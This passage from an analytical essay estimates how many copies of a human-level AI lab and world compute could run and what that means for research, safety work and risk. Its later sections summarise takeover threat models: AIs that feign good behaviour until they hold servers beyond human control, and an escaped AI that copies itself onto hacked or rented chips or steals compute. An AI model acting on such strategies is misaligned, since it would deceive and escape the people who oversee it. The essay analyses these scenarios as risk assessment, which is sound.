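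The developer would need to negotiate with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google and Meta would be reluctant to supply a competitor, though. An American company could reach most of the world's chips within the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China.

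The whole company's compute is a better starting point than the training cluster's or the world's, because a developer controls all of its own chips and can move many of them to a new model. How many it would move depends on whether it keeps training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* finds that a lab does best to divide its compute about evenly between the two. In the simplest case, doubling the training compute halves the inference compute that each task needs, so the lab's output is proportional to its training compute multiplied by its inference compute. With ten units of compute, an even split gives 5 × 5, or 25, while a nine-to-one split gives 9 × 1, or 9. A lab that kept the even split after reaching human level would run copies on half its chips, and one that stopped training could run twice as many.

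### What the companies have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference on both rented and owned chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million to 2.55 million |
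| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 840,000 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 610,000 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 620,000 | 550,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million chips. The figure for Anthropic is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The figure for DeepMind depends on a guess that it uses a little under half of Google's chips.

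The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install, so probably 12 to 16 million were running. The five labs therefore used 38% to 51% of the running capacity. Much of the rest was used to recommend posts and advertisements, run models from smaller developers, or do work unrelated to language.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, which is close to the optimal split in Epoch AI's theory. "Research" here includes training, but most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent a larger share on research. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research and training compute and about $2.7 billion on inference, a 60–40 split.

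These fleets grew quickly during 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasters expected it to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Because newer chips do more with each watt, that would be about 7 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times its earlier computing power. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the start of the year.

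Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it tripled in 2026, about 48 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of the year. Epoch AI also calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's chips and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. By then, the estimated number of copies would be similar whether one counted the leading labs' compute or the whole world's.

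### The calculation

At the start of 2026, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a combined rated speed of 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. At 10% utilisation, which is within the 5% to 30% range that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a day.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 was 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, and a model with 150 billion needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. So the chips could process:

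**3 × 10^25 FLOP a day ÷ 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token = 100 trillion tokens a day**

That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, enough for 23 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. The half of the fleet that does research and training could run 12 million copies. All 16 million H100-equivalents in the world could process about 900 trillion tokens a day, enough for 210 million copies.

We can convert tokens into human equivalents using three estimates of how many tokens equal one person's workday. The low estimate is 240,000, based on the speed of human thought. The middle estimate is 2.5 million, near the centre of the range that GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks, and the high estimate is 8 million, the top of that range. METR's counts already include the AI's reasoning, so the reasoning multipliers apply only to the low estimate.

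| Tokens per human workday | Research and training half of OpenAI | All of OpenAI | All the world's running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000, no extra reasoning | 210 million | 420 million | 3.8 billion |
| 240,000 × 10 | 21 million | 42 million | 380 million |
| 240,000 × 100 | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | 38 million |
| 2.5 million, reasoning included | 20 million | 40 million | 360 million |
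| 8 million, reasoning included | 6 million | 13 million | 110 million |

The row with a multiplier of 10 almost matches the row for the middle of METR's range, because GPT-5 already used about ten times as many tokens as a person on those tasks. A multiplier of 100 means human-level work takes about ten times as many tokens as GPT-5 used.

A model with 50 billion active parameters would triple every number in the table, and one with 300 billion would halve them. The first human-level AI could be much larger than GPT-5. With 1.5 trillion active parameters, a multiplier of 100 and only 5% utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet would do the work of about 200,000 people.

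The middle estimate of 40 million is nearly six times Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers, mainly because it includes all of OpenAI's chips, not only those serving customers. If the final training run used a fifth of the chips, as Dean assumed for 2027, those chips alone could do the work of 8 million people. The 6% that AI 2027 reserves for AI researchers could do the work of 2.4 million.

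By the end of 2026, the estimates should be about four times as high for OpenAI and three times as high for the world, which makes the middle estimates 160 million and 1.1 billion copies. These may understate the growth, because Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents rose much faster than its 8-bit computing power.

### A check against measured hardware

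The calculation so far counts only arithmetic, but memory also limits how fast chips can generate tokens. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to SemiAnalysis' benchmark runs of Kimi, then used it to estimate how many tokens a second all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they ran a model like Kimi. These chips supply about 40% of the world's FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated that they could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

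Kimi has 32 billion active parameters, so a model with 150 billion needs nearly five times as much arithmetic per token. Scaling the result for 25,000 tokens of input to the larger model and to all 16 million running H100-equivalents gives about 220 trillion written tokens a day, roughly a quarter of the 900 trillion in the simple calculation. With 128,000 tokens of input, the total would be only about a fiftieth of the 900 trillion.

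If METR's token counts refer to written tokens, the middle estimate for OpenAI falls from 40 million people to 10 million with medium contexts, or to about 800,000 with long ones. Medium contexts are closer to actual coding work. In the sessions that Artificial Analysis replayed, the average request had about 27,000 tokens of input, although some had as many as 131,000. The drop should also be smaller than calculated, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, while an agent's server can save what it has already processed.

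Li and Bye estimated that all the chips shipped through 2027 could run at most 171 million frontier agents. Memory also explains why their estimate is lower than the 210 million copies calculated above for a much smaller number of chips.

With the corrected figure, we can test Byrnes's bidding argument. If OpenAI's chips do the work of 10 million people, each H100-equivalent does about two hours of human work per hour. At $20 per hour of work, the chip would earn nearly $40 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 an hour to rent the same capacity on long contracts in 2025, so a company with such an AI could offer more than twenty times the going rate. If the AI needed ten times as many tokens, the chip would earn just under $4 an hour, still enough to outbid other customers. If the model were also ten times as large, the chip would earn about 40 cents an hour, and the company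 would lose money renting it.

### How many agents are at work now

OpenAI has published a rare measurement of how much a leading lab uses its own agents. In mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked.

These are hours of running time, and OpenAI doesn't say how much human work the agents finished in them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure doesn't measure output. In eight hours, an agent can finish a week of human work or only an hour's worth.

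OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research organisation. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that all the frontier labs together had roughly 10,000 employees. Even if OpenAI's research organisation were that large, its agents would run for a total of 31,000 workdays each day, equivalent to about 10,000 agents running at any moment. At the start of the year, the half of OpenAI's chips used for research and training could have run 12 million copies by the simple calculation, or 3 million after correcting for medium contexts. The agents at work would be at most about one in 300 of that 3 million.

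OpenAI also reported that, at the prices it charges customers, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Average use was therefore worth at least $940 a day, since the top tenth of researchers contribute at least $700 to the average and the next 40% contribute at least $240. The price of an agent's workday has to be estimated by dividing this average, rather than the median, by 3.1, because the 3.1 is also an average that heavy users pull up. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, since its customer prices have to cover more than computing.

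The simplest explanation for the small number of agents is that the chips are used for other things. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served roughly a billion users, and most of the rest went to experiments and training. The same is true elsewhere. Epoch AI quotes an outside estimate that the world's AI providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. That is nearly half of the 900 trillion calculated above, although nobody knows how many of those tokens came from smaller models.

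Agents also need people to direct them. Over the previous six months, someone at OpenAI had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who has to step in that often can't supervise a thousand agents. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Many researchers were also still learning to use agents. Kahn points out that a few people ran many agents while most used them sparingly.

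More agents would also need more chips for experiments, and a shortage of these chips limits the AI researchers in AI 2027. In August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI expects a shortage of compute to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

Use is nevertheless growing fast. The value of the work that coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers, at customer prices, has recently been doubling about once a month, according to Epoch AI. Going from 10,000 agents to 3 million would take about eight doublings, but the agents would then occupy every chip that OpenAI had for research at the start of the year. A human-level AI could remove the need for constant supervision much sooner than OpenAI could build that many more chips. If OpenAI gave its agents only a tenth of those chips, it could still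 run 300,000 copies, thirty times the most it could have been running in August.

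## What depends on whether the count is thousands or millions?

Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents could transform one company but would hardly change a country's employment figures. The chips OpenAI had at the start of 2026 could have done the work of about 10 million people if a model of GPT-5's size had been good enough to do it. The table compares these two counts, and Karnofsky's 300 million, with the sizes of some groups of people.

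| Group of people | Size | 20,000 AI workers | 10 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planned staff at the end of 2026 | 8,000 | 2.5 times | 1,250 times | 37,500 times |
| Staff of all the frontier labs in 2025 | 10,000 | 2 times | 1,000 times | 30,000 times |
| People with jobs in the United States | 160 million | 0.01% | 6% | 1.9 times |
| People of working age worldwide | 5 billion | 0.0004% | 0.2% | 6% |

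The labs are growing quickly. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees when it set its target of 8,000, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at frontier labs grow two- to threefold a year. Two years of that growth would give the labs 40,000 to 90,000 people at the end of 2027. They could then outnumber the 20,000 AI experts Greenblatt calculated for that date, although each AI would match a top expert and many lab employees don't do research.

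With the lower count, people could also supervise the AI workers. If OpenAI's 8,000 employees did nothing else, each would have to supervise two or three AI workers at the lower count of 20,000, but 1,250 at the higher count of 10 million.

### Could AIs no smarter than people win by numbers?

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers" in fields such as hacking, persuasion and weapons research. Much of the early writing on AI takeover imagined a superintelligence with such powers. Karnofsky instead supposes that AIs with ordinary human skills coordinate against people, and leaves why they would do so to other essays.

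Karnofsky's 300 million AIs would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1 and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. That comparison is cautious because he counts each copy as one worker, while copies running around the clock would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees. The AIs could also earn money to rent more chips, and they could find ways to run more copies on each chip, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

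People could respond by switching off the computers, but Karnofsky expects that hostile AIs would mostly behave well until they had servers beyond human control, perhaps on property that human allies had rented for them. He doesn't think rival companies and governments having their own AIs would help if all the AIs cooperated. He also has little confidence in warning signs, because people can go quickly from peace to civil war once they see a chance to win.

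The researcher Carl Shulman describes a world that deliberately runs only a few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto any chips it managed to hack or rent, make money and keep growing.

The January 2025 LessWrong post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* objected that all this looks much less plausible if the first human-level AIs cost as much to run as o3 did, about $3,000 a task. Its author became less worried about AIs that win by numbers or speed, and slightly more worried about AIs that think better than people. The post adds that anyone who stole such a model would get little work out of it unless they were very rich.

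Greenblatt assumes that an hour of one top expert's work would take $3,000 of computing. A full-time job, which fills about a quarter of the hours in a year, would then cost about $6.6 million a year. An escaped AI that sold this work at a human expert's rate of $300 an hour would lose money on every copy, so it couldn't pay for more copies by working. It could still steal computing power, but it would have to steal far more to accomplish anything, and people would be more likely to notice. Ord points out that the cost would also make it harder for the developer to run more copies.

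A commenter replied that a few slow geniuses and a crowd of ordinary workers are two uses of the same chips. Karnofsky makes a similar point in a footnote, saying the developer might run fewer, larger models or more, smaller ones. But he assumed their total output would at least match that of several hundred million human-like workers, and an expensive first system wouldn't achieve that. If AI reaches human level only through long reasoning, shortening the reasoning allows more workers to run at once but leaves them below human level. They wouldn't be the population Karnofsky described, but they could still be important, since Finnveden expected AI to out-produce human researchers first through large amounts of weaker work.

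One experiment suggests that a group of agents uses compute slightly less effectively than a single agent, even on fairly simple questions. *PACE* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, re-examines work by Tran and Kiela, who gave a single agent and a group of debating agents the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that combine several facts. With 100 tokens, the debaters scored 7.7 percentage points higher, but neither side had enough tokens to finish reasoning. The single agent led by about one point with 500 tokens and by 2 to 4 points with 1,000 to 10,000.

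### Why a thousand times the copies do less than a thousand times the work

Some parts of a job can't start until others are finished. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much this limits a machine with many processors, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts it to teams of agents. If agents can divide up a fraction *F* of the job, and coordination leaves each of *N* agents working at a fraction *E* of its full efficiency, then:

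**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − F) + F ÷ (N × E))**

In the paper's example, a team reviews a program's code, with *F* and *E* both at 0.8. Four agents finish 2.2 times as fast as one, and sixteen finish 3.8 times as fast. No team can finish more than five times as fast, because a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence. A million copies would be hardly any faster than a thousand at this job, though they could do many more such jobs at once.

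A team of agents sometimes does worse than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents that all had the same amount of compute. On a web-browsing test, where agents can explore different pages at once, one kind of team did 9% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step restricts the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Adding agents also tended to lower the score when a single agent was already right more than 45% of the time, which is a bad sign for teams of very capable AIs. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), adding agents to web-software projects at first made each one more efficient, but larger teams lost efficiency to coordination.

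Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) represents this with a standard statistical model in which the errors of any two agents have the same correlation, *ρ*. The average of *N* agents' answers is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent answers:

**N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

However large *N* gets, the copies are never worth more than 1 ÷ *ρ* independent estimators, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this correlation in rough numerical estimates. For two answers from the same model, it was between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the set of questions. At 0.9, a million copies are worth about 1.1 independent estimators. For different models, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.60, so a mixed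 team does better, but at 0.6 even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Teams of 30 typically reduced the error by only 1% to 2%.

Some of this would happen even if the agents weren't copies. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested groups of three copies on the cooperative card game Hanabi, where each copy had to interpret a teammate's behaviour. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and this alone would make all three copies fail together about 4 to 11 times as often as if their errors were independent. A group of people would also fail together on the hardest cases.

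These results apply when copies work on the same question. Copies working on different questions can still get a lot more done, but they are less likely than a varied group of people to catch each other's errors.

AI research also needs chips for experiments, which is why Dean gave AI 2027's researchers only 6% of the company's computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimated in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. It can do so quite easily in their baseline model, but the estimate fell to about zero when they allowed for frontier experiments getting larger, which means adding researchers achieves nothing without adding chips. A lab in that position, with just enough chips to test the ideas of 20,000 researchers, would gain nothing from 10 million. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.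 They also quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which leaves a smaller share for everything else.

### How much more research could millions do?

Standard economic models of research add up everyone's work, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

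In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many different tasks, and a shortage of work on any of them holds back the rest. AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, and people have to do the others. However many copies run, total research output can't exceed:

**human researchers × (1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))**

Here *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The table applies the full model to 10,000 human researchers, about the number of people at the frontier labs in 2025, and gives total research output as a multiple of what those researchers would produce without AI.

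| Share of research tasks AI can do | With 20,000 human equivalents | With 10 million | With an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 960 | 130,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, running 500 times as many copies roughly doubles research output. If it can do 99%, the same increase multiplies output by 320. The first human-level AI can by definition do nearly every remote task, so the difference between thousands and millions of copies matters far more for it than for earlier systems.

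The larger numbers are probably too high because the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate some of each other's discoveries. Tadepalli represents this by raising research output to a power between 0 and 1. If the power were 0.5, for example, 100 times as much research would speed up progress only tenfold.

Tadepalli examined whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. AI would have to both take over the remaining human tasks and become more efficient quickly enough, because only greater efficiency would allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. Judging by recent progress, AI is taking over tasks at more than three times the required rate, but its efficiency is improving at only 1.07 times the required rate. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the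 probability that research will keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different model and reach a more cautious conclusion. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by 15%. A rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9% per point. That estimate relies on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive, which is probably an exaggeration. But the effect of each point seems to be growing.

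### What could 20,000 experts do for safety?

Ord sees an advantage in the first human-level AI being expensive. If it costs more than the people it could replace, companies have little reason to use it for ordinary jobs. Policymakers could then see it demonstrated, and researchers could use it for safety work, before it transforms society.

In three months, 20,000 human equivalents would do 5,000 researcher-years of work, as much as 1,000 human safety researchers would do in five years. That would take all of the company's computing power, worth about $33 billion at Greenblatt's figure of $15 million an hour. If the company gave safety a tenth of its computing power, worth $3.3 billion, it would get 500 researcher-years. A field of 1,000 people would do 250 researcher-years of work in the same three months, so adding the AIs' work would triple the field's output.

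The AI experts would be most useful for work that divides easily, such as testing a model's behaviour in thousands of situations or repeating earlier experiments. They would help less with a theory in which every step depends on the last, especially if each copy needs to reason at great length. People would also have to decide which results to trust. Agreement among 20,000 copies would be weak evidence that the AI itself is safe, because the copies probably share the same flaws.

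Ord's idea also requires the developer to show the system to other people. In a comment on the January 2025 post, the writer Gwern argued that a lab whose model costs 1,000 times too much to run has good reason not to release it. The lab could distil the model's reasoning into the next one and repeat this, cutting the cost each time, until a model was cheap enough to sell. Outsiders, including policymakers, might then not see human-level AI until it was already cheap.

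### How long would the count stay low?

Greenblatt expected the number of human equivalents to grow more than 20-fold a year. He based this on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which came out roughly a year and a half after GPT-4 and was about as capable at a hundredth of the price. He admitted picking a striking example, but he thought AI's own contribution to research would more than make up for that. If the number grew 50-fold in a year, it would go from 20,000 to a million.

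His guess that the shortage might last three months or less requires much faster growth. At 50-fold a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become only 53,000 in three months. To reach a million in that time, the number would have to grow 50-fold.

Recent price data show efficiency improving more slowly than Greenblatt assumed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI gives the same range. Epoch AI's older estimate of 9- to 900-fold is less useful here because it doesn't account for reasoning models and may be distorted by models that had seen the test questions in training.

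However, spending on compute is also growing, threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With prices falling 5- to 10-fold, this would increase the number of human equivalents 15- to 40-fold a year, which is close to Greenblatt's range.

Tadepalli estimates that better software alone makes AI about 2.5 times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. We have to multiply this figure by the growth in computing power instead of spending. OpenAI's computing power was expected to grow about fourfold in 2026. The table also includes Roodman and Bye's finding that costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a new score.

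| Basis | Yearly gain in cost or efficiency | Yearly growth in spending or computing power | Yearly growth in the count | Months from 20,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, software only | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold | 20 |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 17 |
| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10-fold | 4-fold | 40-fold | 13 |
| Roodman and Bye, new abilities | 75-fold | 3-fold | 225-fold | 9 |
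| Greenblatt, low end | | | 20-fold | 16 |
| Greenblatt, high end | | | 50-fold | 12 |

At these rates, the count would reach a million in 9 to 20 months. The AI experts might shorten this by making AI more efficient themselves. If they tripled the pace of the software improvements in the first row, efficiency would grow about 16-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and the count would reach a million in 11 months. Gwern's method could also reduce the cost quickly, but he says each new model takes three to six months to train.

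The time it takes to reach a million also depends on the starting number. If the first human-level AI cost the same as a human expert instead of ten times as much, Greenblatt's company would start with 200,000 human equivalents and could reach a million in four to eight months at the rates in the table.

By then, the company could be using its best chips to run more capable AIs. Greenblatt warned that once human-level work is cheap, the money that used to pay for it might buy substantially superhuman work. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, slightly less than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At that pace, if human-level AI took a year to go from thousands of workers to millions, a smaller number of AIs about 14 points ahead of it could be running by the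 end of the year. People would then face both Karnofsky's crowd and something closer to Bostrom's superintelligence.
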